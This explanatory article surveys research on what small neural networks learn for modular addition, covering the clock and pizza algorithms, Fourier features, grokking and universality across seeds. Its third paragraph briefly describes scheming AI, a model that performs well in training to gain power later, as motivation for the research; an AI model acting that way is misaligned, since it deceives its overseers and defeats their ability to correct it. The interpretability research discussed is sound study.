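# Different algorithms for the same arithmetic task: what small neural networks learn from one training run to the next

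## The task, the networks and what counts as a different algorithm

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock, which mathematicians write as 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). The count starts again from 0 whenever it reaches the modulus, here 12. Since about 2022, researchers have trained very small neural networks on this task and then examined their internal workings to find out how they arrive at their answers. The task is useful for this research because its mathematics is completely understood, so researchers have a firm basis for checking claims about what happens inside a network.

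Researchers disagree about whether networks trained on modular addition all learn a single algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that networks with the same training data can reach perfect accuracy by different internal computations. The clock algorithm adds angles, while the pizza algorithm averages points on a circle. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reply in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these are two versions of one procedure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper on the related task of modular multiplication, treats addition as a finished case in which researchers have fully recovered the network's algorithm.

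Whether networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm matters to the debate about scheming AI. A scheming model performs well in training in order to gain power later, for goals that extend beyond the training episode. One argument for expecting such models, the counting argument, assumes that training data doesn't determine what a network computes internally. Small arithmetic networks are among the few whose internal computations researchers can examine.

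### Groups

The numbers 0 to p−1 form a group under addition modulo p. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The rule must meet three conditions: moving the brackets does not change the result, one element (here 0) leaves every other element unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it (modulo 12, adding 4 undoes adding 8).

In modular addition, a + b equals b + a. Many other groups are non-commutative, meaning that the order in which two elements are combined can change the result. The smallest example is the group of reorderings of three objects. Its elements are the six ways of reordering a row such as ABC, and combining two of them means doing one and then the other. Swapping the first two places and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order turns ABC into ACB and then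 CAB.

Every finite group has a multiplication table with one entry for each ordered pair of elements. The six reorderings of three objects, for example, form a group whose table has 36 entries. Training a network on a group means training it to fill in that table. Modular addition is the special case where the table is an addition table. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) did most of their detailed work on the reorderings of five objects, a group of 120 elements whose table has 14,400 entries.

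### The two kinds of network

The studies use two architectures with the same first and last steps. The first step is an embedding, which turns each input into a list of numbers that training adjusts. In the last step, the network computes a score, or logit, for each candidate answer and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

A plain multilayer perceptron needs only one hidden layer between input and output. Chughtai and colleagues' version represents each input as 256 numbers, joins the two lists end to end and feeds them to 128 hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and applies a ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A final set of weights converts the 128 results into logits. The network therefore combines the two inputs only through weighted sums, and the ReLU is the only step that is not a weighted sum.

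A one-layer transformer puts an attention step before the hidden layer. In the standard version from Zhong and colleagues, the network receives a and b as a sequence of two vectors of 128 numbers each. Four attention heads compute from these inputs how much of each vector to copy into the last position. The result passes through 512 hidden ReLU units, and the logits come from that last position. Because the copying weights and the quantities they multiply both depend on the inputs, attention lets the network directly multiply something derived from a by something derived from b. The perceptron has no attention step and can only approximate a product with its ReLUs.

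### Setup, seed and split

A training run takes one such network from random initial weights to trained ones. The training setup is everything the experimenter fixes beforehand apart from the data and the seed: the architecture, its width (how many numbers each layer carries), the optimizer (which adjusts the weights), the learning rate (which sets the size of the adjustments) and the weight decay (which steadily shrinks all weights toward zero). Zhong and colleagues used the optimizer AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 2, for 20,000 passes over the data.

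The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices: the initial weights, the order of the training data and, where it is random, the split of the data into training and test sets. In the runs just described, the network processes the whole training set at every step, so the order doesn't matter. But if a new seed also changes the split, two runs differ in their data as well as their initial weights, and we can't attribute a difference between the trained networks to the initial weights alone.

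With p = 59 there are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. Zhong and colleagues trained on a random 80% of them, about 2,785, and tested on the remaining 696 or so. Chughtai and colleagues trained their main network on only 40% of its table. The held-out pairs are used to detect memorization because, as Chughtai and colleagues observe, a network that stores the training answers and one that has a general procedure are both valid solutions on the training data. Their answers differ only on the held-out pairs.

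The 3,481 pairs are also the only possible inputs, so a network that is right on both the training and the test pairs is right on every input it could receive. For an image classifier or a language model, the test set is only a sample of the possible inputs, and a perfect score doesn't guarantee a correct answer on the next one. Zhong and colleagues discarded the minority of runs that scored below 100% on the held-out pairs, so all the networks they compared give the same answer to every input. These networks can still differ in the size of their logits and in how they compute them.

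### Frequencies

Trained networks of this kind tend to represent each whole number t from 0 to p−1 by the values of waves such as cos(2πkt/p). The integer k is the wave's frequency, the number of complete waves that fit into the range. Together, the cosine and the matching sine, sin(2πkt/p), place t on a circle, at kt/p of a full turn from the start. With p = 59 and k = 1, the numbers sit round the circle in their usual order. With k = 17, each step from t to t + 1 moves 17/59 of a turn, so the sequence goes round the circle seventeen times before it returns to the start.

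For p = 59, there are 29 distinct frequencies. A frequency of 0 gives a constant, which carries no information, so k runs from 1 to 58. These 58 values form 29 pairs, because k and 59 − k give the same cosine at every whole number. For example, 44/59 of a turn forward ends at the same point as 15/59 of a turn backward. The sine changes sign, which traces the same circle in the opposite direction. For a general modulus p, the number of distinct frequencies is p/2, rounded down.

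Because 59 is prime, each of the 29 circles places all 59 numbers at different points, and the circles differ only in the order of the numbers. With a composite modulus, some circles place several numbers at the same point, as McCracken and colleagues show for p = 6. Frequency 2 pairs 0 with 3, 1 with 4, and 2 with 5. Frequency 3 places all the even numbers at one point and all the odd numbers at another.

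A network seldom needs all the available frequencies. One network that Zhong and colleagues examined relied mainly on three circles, with frequencies 17, 3 and 44 (44 is equivalent to 15). There are 3,654 ways to choose three frequencies out of 29. If all were equally likely, two such networks would share the same three in about one of every 3,654 comparisons, even if they used their frequencies in exactly the same way.

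### Reverse engineering and the universality hypothesis

Reverse engineering a network means working back from its weights to a description of the steps it uses to compute its output. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of image classifiers. The paper defines a feature as a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of the layer's units (often just one unit). A feature typically responds to something one can describe, such as a curve at a certain angle. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. By the paper's demanding standard, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

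The arithmetic studies apply the same standard by deleting parts of the network. In their network for the reorderings of five objects, Chughtai and colleagues removed from the hidden layer the directions that, according to their explanation, contributed most to the answers. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.8 that guessing evenly among the 120 answers would give. When they removed directions that played no part in their explanation, the loss did not change.

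This is laborious, so claims about what all networks do rest on close study of one or a few networks and summary measurements of the rest. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analysed the weights of one main network in detail, then examined how far the result carried over to other seeds, architectures and prime moduli. Chughtai and colleagues took the same approach.

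How safe that step is depends on the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar internals. Li, Yosinski and colleagues ran an early test in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained four image classifiers from different random initializations, and all four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. They then matched each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity correlated with it best. In the first layer, the correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. A core set of features recurred across networks, but some features in one network had no counterpart in another.

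Olah and colleagues stated the hypothesis in its general form, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They acknowledged that their own evidence was anecdotal, consisting of curve detectors and a few similar features in several well-known image networks. They also noted that matching features by correlation can mislead, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will correlate strongly even though they are different things. In their view, if the hypothesis holds, researchers can hope to catalogue features once, in a kind of periodic table, but if it mostly fails, they will have to concentrate on a handful of important models, one at a time.

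Group tasks allow a cleaner test, because the features a network could use are known from the mathematics. Chughtai and colleagues split the universality hypothesis in two. Strong universality is the claim that all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that their circuits belong to one family with common principles, but that which members of the family a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

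### Four levels of comparison

Two networks can be the same or different at four levels:

- weights: whether the stored numbers are the same;
- features: whether they use the same frequencies (or, for other groups, the corresponding building blocks);
- mechanism: whether they go through the same steps;
- input-output function: whether they give the same answer to every input.

Whether two networks count as using different algorithms depends on the level at which they are compared. Four hand-made networks for addition modulo 7 illustrate this. Each is given the sum 3 + 5, which equals 1 modulo 7.

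The original network uses frequency 1 and adds angles. It places 3 at 3/7 of a turn and 5 at 5/7. The sum is 8/7, which is the same point as 1/7, where the network places 1.

The shuffled network is a copy of the original with its hidden units in a different order and their connections moved along with them. Li and colleagues note that any network has many such equivalents. A network with 128 hidden units has more than 10²¹⁵.

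The frequency-2 network also adds angles, but its seven numbers are spaced so that counting through them goes round the circle twice. The number 3 sits at 6/7 of a turn and 5 at 3/7. Their angles add to 9/7, which is the same point as 2/7, the position of 1.

The lookup network has 49 hidden units, one for each pair of inputs. The unit for (3, 5) activates only when the first input is 3 and the second is 5, and it then raises the logit of 1.

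| Compared with the original | Weights | Features | Mechanism | Input-output function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | different | same | same | same |
| Frequency 2 | different | different | same | same |
| Lookup | different | different | different | same |

The frequency-2 network runs the same algorithm as the original if "algorithm" means the steps, but not if it means the features. People can therefore agree on the facts and still give different answers. McCracken and colleagues think much of the confusion over universality comes from this ambiguity. They borrow a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses to solve it, and the physical implementation of that algorithm.

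The harder cases are within the mechanism level, because steps can be described in more or less detail. McCracken and colleagues give the example of breadth-first search, a standard method that explores a network of linked points by visiting all the neighbors of the starting point, then all of their neighbors, and so on. One programmer may write it with a queue and another with a linked list. Their machine code will differ considerably, but both will say that they wrote breadth-first search. On this view, the clock and the pizza are also two implementations of the same algorithm.

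However, coarser descriptions make it easier to find agreement between networks. The coarsest description gives only the input-output function, which is by definition the same for all networks with perfect accuracy. The claim that they share one algorithm is therefore informative only if it rules out some other procedure that would also get every answer right. The lookup network is easy to rule out, because a network cannot look up answers to pairs it never trained on. The clock and the pizza both answer those pairs correctly, so whether they count as one algorithm depends on the steps between the embedding and the logits.

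## 2022 to early 2023: one algorithm, the clock, is found in a trained network

Researchers first examined the inner workings of these networks to explain an odd delay in their learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small two-layer transformers to fill in missing entries in tables of arithmetic and group operations. In one run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered nearly all the training pairs correctly within 1,000 optimization steps, but it did little better than chance on the held-out pairs for the first 100,000 steps and approached perfect accuracy on them only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking.

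These networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so they had to learn from the equations alone that 5 comes after 4. Power and colleagues point out that, for such a network, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p−1, apart from the names of the symbols. Likewise, division modulo 97 is equivalent to subtraction modulo 96. Four years later, *The Discrete-Log Clock* reported that a transformer trained on multiplication relies on this equivalence.

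Power and colleagues also saw a first hint of the circles. When they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition, the numbers reached by repeatedly adding 8 formed a continuous line. The pattern was clearer in networks trained with weight decay.

### Memorizing and generalizing

Grokking is the change from storing the training answers to computing them. A network that has stored the answers already gets every training pair right, so something in the training process other than the need to get those pairs right must favor the general procedure.

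In most of these experiments, that something is weight decay. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) describes two opposing pressures. A network with perfect accuracy can still lower its training loss by making the correct logits larger, which requires larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and training settles where the two pressures balance. Memorizing requires more weight for every extra pair, while a general procedure needs the same amount however many pairs there are. Above a certain number of training pairs, the general procedure can therefore reach the same loss with smaller weights, so weight decay favors it. *Omnigrok* (2022) also finds the overfitted solutions among networks with large weights.

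The experiments in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, the fuller study that Nanda, Chan and colleagues published in January 2023, fit this account. With p = 113, networks trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs had not generalized after 40,000 passes over the data. Those trained on 30% to 50% generalized late, and those trained on 60% or more generalized immediately. With p = 53, 30% of the pairs is only about 840, and networks trained on that many never generalized with a weight decay of 1 but did with a weight decay of 5.

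It is less clear why the network memorizes first. Nanda and Lieberum suggest that each part of a general procedure is of little use until the others are in place, so training strengthens the parts slowly at first, whereas storing an answer doesn't require such coordination. They call this explanation speculative.

Weight decay is not always necessary, though. Power and colleagues switched it off in the million-step run, even though they found that it more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other changes they tried. Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformers did not generalize without weight decay or a substitute such as dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training.

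### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues mainly studied a one-layer transformer the same size as Zhong and colleagues'. It reads an equals sign after the two inputs, and its logits come from that position. With p = 113 there are 12,769 pairs of inputs, and the researchers trained on 30% of them, about 3,830. They ran AdamW for 40,000 passes with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The network generalized after around 10,000 passes.

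Nanda and colleagues worked out the following procedure from the network's weights. They called it Fourier multiplication, and Zhong and colleagues later named it the clock. For one frequency k, let w = 2πk/p.

1. The embedding places each input on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), and b becomes (cos(wb), sin(wb)).

2. The attention and hidden layers multiply the coordinates of the two points and combine the products:

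   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

   These are the coordinates of a new point, whose angle is the sum of the two input angles.

3. The final weights compare the new point with the position of every candidate answer c:

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

   This is the logit of c. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo p.

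The network needs no separate step to wrap around at p, because a full turn of the circle leads back to the starting point. Step 1 is simple because the embedding is a lookup table that can hold any value for each symbol, and step 3 is simple because it is a weighted sum with fixed weights, cos(wc) and sin(wc). Only step 2 requires the network to multiply two quantities that both depend on the input.

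Take the clock-face example 8 + 6 with p = 12 and k = 1, so that each number is worth 30°. The number 8 sits at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.866), and 6 sits at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0). Step 2 gives:

- first coordinate: (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5
- second coordinate: (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866

The point (0.5, 0.866) is at 60°, which is the position of the number 2. In step 3, the candidate 2 gets the highest logit, 1, so the network predicts 2. Its neighbors 1 and 3 get 0.866, the next two (0 and 4) get 0.5, and the number directly opposite, 8, gets −1.

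### Why one circle is not enough

With 12 numbers on the circle, the correct answer's logit is 0.134 higher than the next highest. With 113 numbers, the gap is much smaller. At frequency 14, the candidate 8 places away from the correct answer is only 1/113 of a turn from it and gets a logit of 0.998. The network would still be right every time, but such a small gap would give it a high loss.

Adding a second frequency solves most of this. At frequency 35, the same candidate is almost opposite the correct answer and scores −0.990, so its total across the two frequencies is about 0.01, compared with 2 for the correct answer. The candidate 16 places away still scores high at both frequencies, with 0.994 at 14 and 0.961 at 35, but a third frequency, 52, gives it a negative score. Nanda and colleagues' main network adds up five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five waves peak together at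 the correct answer and partly cancel everywhere else.

### The evidence from one network

Only six of the 56 available frequencies had substantial weight in the network's embedding, and the later layers used five of these. The same five appeared in the weights from the hidden layer to the logits. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, approximated those weights with an error under 0.55%.

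Nanda and colleagues then measured what the hidden layer contained along each of the ten directions. For the cosine at frequency 14, they found 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb). The identity in step 2 requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. A single wave in a + b accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation along each direction. The logits also fit the formula closely. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), each with a fitted coefficient, accounted for 95% of the variation across all 113 × 113 × 113 logits (about 1.44 million).

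A good fit could still miss what the network depends on, so the researchers also changed the network and measured the loss on the held-out pairs.

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the waves in a + b from those formulas | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
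| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions from the hidden layer | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. Keeping only the ten directions halves the original network's loss. That loss was already close to zero, so the improvements in the table are tiny in absolute terms, but they indicate that the parts outside the explanation were mostly noise.

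Similar deletions during training showed that the clock formed gradually, before accuracy on the held-out pairs jumped. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized, and removing the five frequencies from its logits did little harm on the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, removing them did more and more damage because the network was building the clock alongside its stored answers, but accuracy on the held-out pairs barely moved. It jumped only in the next stage, which lasted until about pass 14,000, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution.

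### How the network multiplies

The evidence is weakest for step 2. Most of the tests above show that the hidden layer contains waves in a + b and that the logits depend on them, but not how the network multiplied the coordinates to get those waves.

Attention computes some of the products needed for step 2. In two of the four heads, the share of attention given to a rather than b follows a wave of a single frequency, 35 in one head and 52 in the other. The content that each of these heads copies is concentrated on the same frequency as its attention, and multiplying the share by the content gives the products. The other two heads both use frequency 42, but their attention patterns are mirror images that cancel out, so together they only amplify the embeddings.

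That leaves the hidden units to produce the products for the remaining three frequencies. A ReLU cannot multiply exactly, but Nanda and Lieberum show that it can come close:

ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa)cos(wb)

The last term is a product. The others are unwanted, so the weights after the hidden layer have to combine many units to cancel them. Nanda and Lieberum found this use of ReLUs very surprising and called the details of the multiplication highly convoluted. In a later review of the post, Nanda acknowledged that they hadn't fully understood some details of even this small model. The clock also differs from its later rival in step 2, and some researchers now doubt that trained networks run the clock at all.

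### What changed with the seed

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same setup and different seeds.

| Network | Frequencies used | Test loss | Loss without these frequencies | Loss with only these frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 0.00000024 | not reported in this form | 0.00000007 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 0.00000021 | 6.5 | 0.00000006 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 0.00000021 | 11 | 0.00000006 |
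| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 0.00000021 | 6.7 | 0.00000006 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 0.00000023 | 6.8 | 0.00000006 |

Each network used a different set of three to five frequencies, and no frequency appeared in more than two networks. All five networks finished memorizing by about pass 1,400, but they generalized at different times. The pattern of the computation stayed the same. In the four additional networks, a single wave in a + b accounted for at least 92.7% of the variation along every direction the researchers checked.

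On this evidence, these networks therefore differ in their weights and features but not in their mechanism. In the discussion below the post, Nanda argued that solutions with different frequencies are analogous, but that their weights are far apart and reordering the hidden units cannot turn one into another. He and Lieberum thought that the choice and number of frequencies were arbitrary. Later studies have investigated why a run keeps the frequencies it does.

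Nanda and colleagues extended the comparison to 21 networks trained with weight decay, using a different share of the data, a different prime modulus or a second layer. They concluded that all 21 used some variation of the same algorithm. In 20 of them, the formula accounted for between 84% and 99% of the variation in the logits. In the other, which was trained on 80% of the pairs and used only two frequencies, it accounted for 63.9%. In networks trained with light dropout instead of weight decay, which used eight or nine frequencies, it accounted for 71% to 74%.

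The term "variation" is broad here. Both summary measurements for these networks, the fit of the logits and the fit of the waves in a + b, describe the output of the multiplication. A network that produced similar waves in a different way could score well on both.

### Gromov's formula for the weights

The circles do not seem to require a transformer or weight decay. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained a perceptron with one hidden layer, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. Its hidden units square their input instead of applying a ReLU. This simpler network also grokked, and its weights turned into waves.

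Gromov also wrote down a set of weights that solves the task without any training. In this formula, a hidden unit of frequency k receives

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are phases, fixed amounts by which each wave is shifted. Squaring a sum of two terms produces, among other things, twice their product. For two cosines, this is

2 cos(x)cos(y) = cos(x+y) + cos(x−y)

so the unit's output contains a wave in a + b, shifted by φ₁ + φ₂. It also contains unwanted waves in 2a, 2b and a − b. The unit's weight toward each candidate c is another wave, cos(wc + φ₃).

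The formula works because the phases, though otherwise random, satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. This condition cancels the shifts in the wave cos(w(a+b−c)), so the wave lines up across all the hidden units and adds to a high total at the correct answer. The unwanted waves keep their random shifts and largely cancel one another. The solution is approximate, but it improves with more hidden units because the unwanted waves cancel more completely.

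Trained networks came close to this formula. In networks trained with either gradient descent or AdamW, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered strongly around zero, and the clustering was tighter with AdamW. The trained networks needed fewer hidden units for perfect accuracy than the formula did, because training can adjust the individual phases, while the formula's phases are random.

Gromov also tried other tasks. For a² + b² modulo p, the same solution works if the waves run over a² and b² instead of a and b, and training found that solution too. For a³ + ab² + b, he had no formula, and his networks never exceeded 1% accuracy on held-out pairs. Because the periodic weights appear in a form that fits the task, they are hard to dismiss as a product of one architecture.

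Later work strengthened the result. In *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024), a network trained to add four numbers modulo 11 learned weights that qualitatively resembled the corresponding formula. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues, who proved an exact version for networks with squaring units and a hidden layer at least 4(p−1) units wide. Every such network that maximizes the margin (roughly, the correct answer's lead for a given size of weights) consists of waves that obey Gromov's phase condition.

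The theorem also requires such a network to use every available frequency at least once, as Gromov's solution does. With p = 97, there are 48. Nanda and colleagues trained five networks with p = 113, their main one and four others that differed only in their seeds. Each used between three and five of the 56 available frequencies. The task can explain why both kinds of network use waves, but not, by itself, how many frequencies they use.

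### The view in spring 2023

By the spring of 2023, the work on modular addition looked like a success for reverse engineering. The ICLR machine learning conference chose *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for an oral presentation. Gromov claimed that what his networks had learned was completely interpretable. Chughtai and colleagues had already presented the clock as a special case of an algorithm for any finite group. They found that the features varied from run to run but the family of circuits stayed the same.

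Zhong and colleagues summed up the prevailing view when they wrote that several recent studies had suggested that networks reliably rediscover known algorithms for well-understood tasks. For modular addition, the known algorithm was the one people use to read a clock, and the seed seemed to determine only which frequencies a network used. But nobody had yet described a second procedure that could produce similar logits from the same circles, so researchers had no alternative to test the clock against.

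## Mid-2023: the pizza algorithm and which networks learn it

The clock has to multiply the coordinates of two points, so a natural place to look for a rival is a network that has trouble multiplying. Zhong and colleagues trained such a network for the study they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. They compared two one-layer transformers that had learned addition modulo 59. Model B is the standard version, in which the inputs determine how much of each vector the attention heads copy. In Model A the copying weights are constant, so every head copies both vectors in full, whatever the inputs are. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two labels, evidently by mistake.)

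Constant attention can only add, so Model A's hidden layer receives little more than the sum of the two embeddings, and the network works much like a perceptron. Both models reached perfect accuracy and placed the numbers on circles, but Model A's logits did not fit the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues worked out another algorithm that did fit them, which they called the pizza algorithm.

### Averaging two points

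The pizza starts from the same circle as the clock and ends with the same comparison between a point and every candidate answer c. Two steps in between are different:

1. The network averages the points for a and b, which gives their midpoint.
2. The hidden layer doubles the midpoint's angle.

With w = 2πk/p as before, the midpoint's coordinates follow from two standard identities:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

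(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

On the right-hand side, cos(w(a+b)/2) and sin(w(a+b)/2) are the coordinates of a point at half the sum of the two angles. The factor cos(w(a−b)/2) depends only on the difference between the inputs. Its size sets the midpoint's distance from the center, and when it is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the center from that point.

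Doubling the angle turns half the sum into the whole sum. It also makes the change of side harmless, because twice half a turn is a full turn. The new point lies at the angle w(a+b), as in the clock, but its distance from the center is still |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. The comparison with c then gives the pizza's logit:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the clock's logit multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the two inputs move apart on the circle.

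In the earlier example of 8 + 6 modulo 12, with k = 1, the number 8 is at (−0.5, −0.866) and 6 is at (−1, 0), so the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.433). It lies 0.866 from the center at an angle of 210°. Doubling the angle gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of the number 2.

Other pairs with the same sum lead to the same place:

| Pair | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the center | Doubled angle |
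|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 30° | 1 | 60° |
| 0 + 2 | 30° | 0.866 | 60° |
| 11 + 3 | 30° | 0.5 | 60° |
| 10 + 4 | none | 0 | none |
| 9 + 5 | 210° | 0.5 | 60° |
| 8 + 6 | 210° | 0.866 | 60° |
| 7 + 7 | 210° | 1 | 60° |

All seven midpoints lie on one line through the center. Each of the 12 answers has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc, which give the pizza algorithm its name. Unlike the clock algorithm, which works on the rim of the circle, the pizza algorithm uses the whole disc.

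### Doubling an angle with ReLUs

The pizza needs no multiplication, because absolute values are enough to double an angle approximately. A pair of ReLUs gives an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and for any angle t

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The two sides agree at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than about 0.17. Turning the axes by 45° gives a matching approximation for sin 2t. For a midpoint (x, y), the doubled point is therefore roughly

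- first coordinate: |x| − |y|
- second coordinate: (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

For 8 + 6 this gives (0.317, 0.612), whereas exact doubling would give (0.433, 0.75). The approximate point is at 63° instead of 60° and somewhat too close to the center. The answer is still correct, because candidate 2 gets a logit of 0.69, ahead of 3 with 0.61 and 1 with 0.58.

Trained networks do this less neatly. Zhong and colleagues analyzed the weights of a perceptron that adds the two embeddings and passes the sum through two hidden layers. For one of its circles, the network used 44 units in the first hidden layer, each applying a ReLU to a different weighted sum of the two coordinates. As the direction t changes, their combined output stays close to 8 cos(2t + 2), a wave in the doubled angle with a fixed shift. Removing the second hidden layer's ReLUs left accuracy at 100% and slightly lowered the loss. Later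 studies examined more closely why many ReLUs add up to a wave in the doubled angle.

The factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| depends less on such details. Zhong and colleagues proved that any weighted sum of the four input coordinates that treats a and b alike equals cos(w(a−b)/2) times some function of a + b. They therefore identify the pizza algorithm by this factor in the logits rather than by the exact circuit. This definition groups networks with quite different hidden units under one name, which matters for the later dispute.

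### Opposite points and the second circle

The same factor is the pizza's weakness. On the 12-number circle, 1 and 7 lie directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center. The same is true of 2 and 8, and of 3 and 9. The three sums are 8, 10 and 0, but averaging on this circle produces the same point for all three pairs, so later steps can't use it to distinguish the pairs. The clock doesn't have this problem, because it can add two angles however far apart they are.

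If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 59 and k = 1, two inputs that differ by 29 have a factor of only 0.027. The correct answer still has the highest logit in the formula, but its lead is so small that a small error elsewhere in the network can reverse it.

A second frequency fixes this. For inputs that differ by 29, the factor at k = 2 is 0.999. Frequency 2 has its own weak pairs, such as inputs that differ by 15. Its factor for those is 0.027, but the factor at k = 1 is 0.698. Both the clock and pizza algorithms need several frequencies to widen the gap between the correct answer and other answers, but only the pizza algorithm also needs them to compensate for each other's weak pairs.

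Model A had a more specific repair as well. Alongside each of its three main circles it had another circle with twice the frequency, which Zhong and colleagues call an accompanying pizza. At twice the frequency, the midpoint already points in the direction w(a+b), where w belongs to the main circle, so the network can use it without doubling the angle. The accompanying circle adds this term to the logit of c:

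−cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

For nearly opposite inputs, −cos(w(a−b)) is close to 1, so the term supports the correct answer where the main circle gives almost no support. For equal inputs, the term is −1 and counts against the correct answer, but the main circle's support is strongest for those inputs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one accompanying circle in the embedding, this formula accounted for more than 97% of the variation in Model A's logits.

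By the end of training, the accompanying circles contributed little. The three circles alone gave an accuracy of 16.7%. They seem to matter more early in training. In a constant-attention network trained for only 600 passes, removing one lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form early to compensate for the weak pairs and that weight decay later removes most of their influence.

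### Two measurements

Analyzing every network by hand would take too long, so Zhong and colleagues turned two differences between the formulas into measurements that a program can make on any trained network.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to the two inputs. For a given a, b and c, the gradient with respect to a lists how fast the logit of c would change if each number in the embedding of a changed slightly. The gradient with respect to b is the corresponding list for b. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity of the two lists (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite), averaged over 100 random combinations of a, b and c.

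A network that uses only the sum of the two embeddings scores exactly 1, because changing either embedding has the same effect. In the clock, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b's. The clock's formula, taken literally, gives a similarity of cos(w(a−b)), which averages 0 over all pairs.

Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Model A's score follows largely from its design, since its hidden layer receives the sum of the embeddings plus a direct copy of the second one. The score is good evidence against the clock but little evidence of what Model A does instead. Model B's score is well above the 0 of an ideal clock, but the difference may only reflect how the network would respond to points off its circles, which the formula does not cover. The score is therefore compatible with a clock but does not confirm one.

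Distance irrelevance uses only the logits of correct answers. It sorts the 3,481 input pairs into 59 groups by a − b and calculates the standard deviation of the correct logits within each group. The distance irrelevance is the average of these 59 values divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is 0 for an ideal pizza algorithm, where all pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit, and close to 1 if the difference does not affect the logits.

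On this measure, Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as the typical range for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks. The measure is undefined for an ideal clock, which gives every correct answer the same logit, so the calculation would divide 0 by 0. A high value in a real network therefore reflects variation that the clock formula doesn't predict. When Model B was reduced to a single circle, that variation depended on a + b. This surprised Zhong and colleagues, who suspected that the final comparison with the candidate answers becomes imprecise when the other circles are missing.

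When the two measurements disagree, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the deciding sign of a pizza and gradient symmetricity near 1 as ruling out a clock. A network can therefore count as neither.

### Testing the formula one circle at a time

The strongest evidence for the pizza algorithm comes from running Model A with most of its embedding removed. Zhong and colleagues left the rest of the network unchanged and kept only two of the embedding's principal components (the directions along which it varies most), which are enough to represent one circle.

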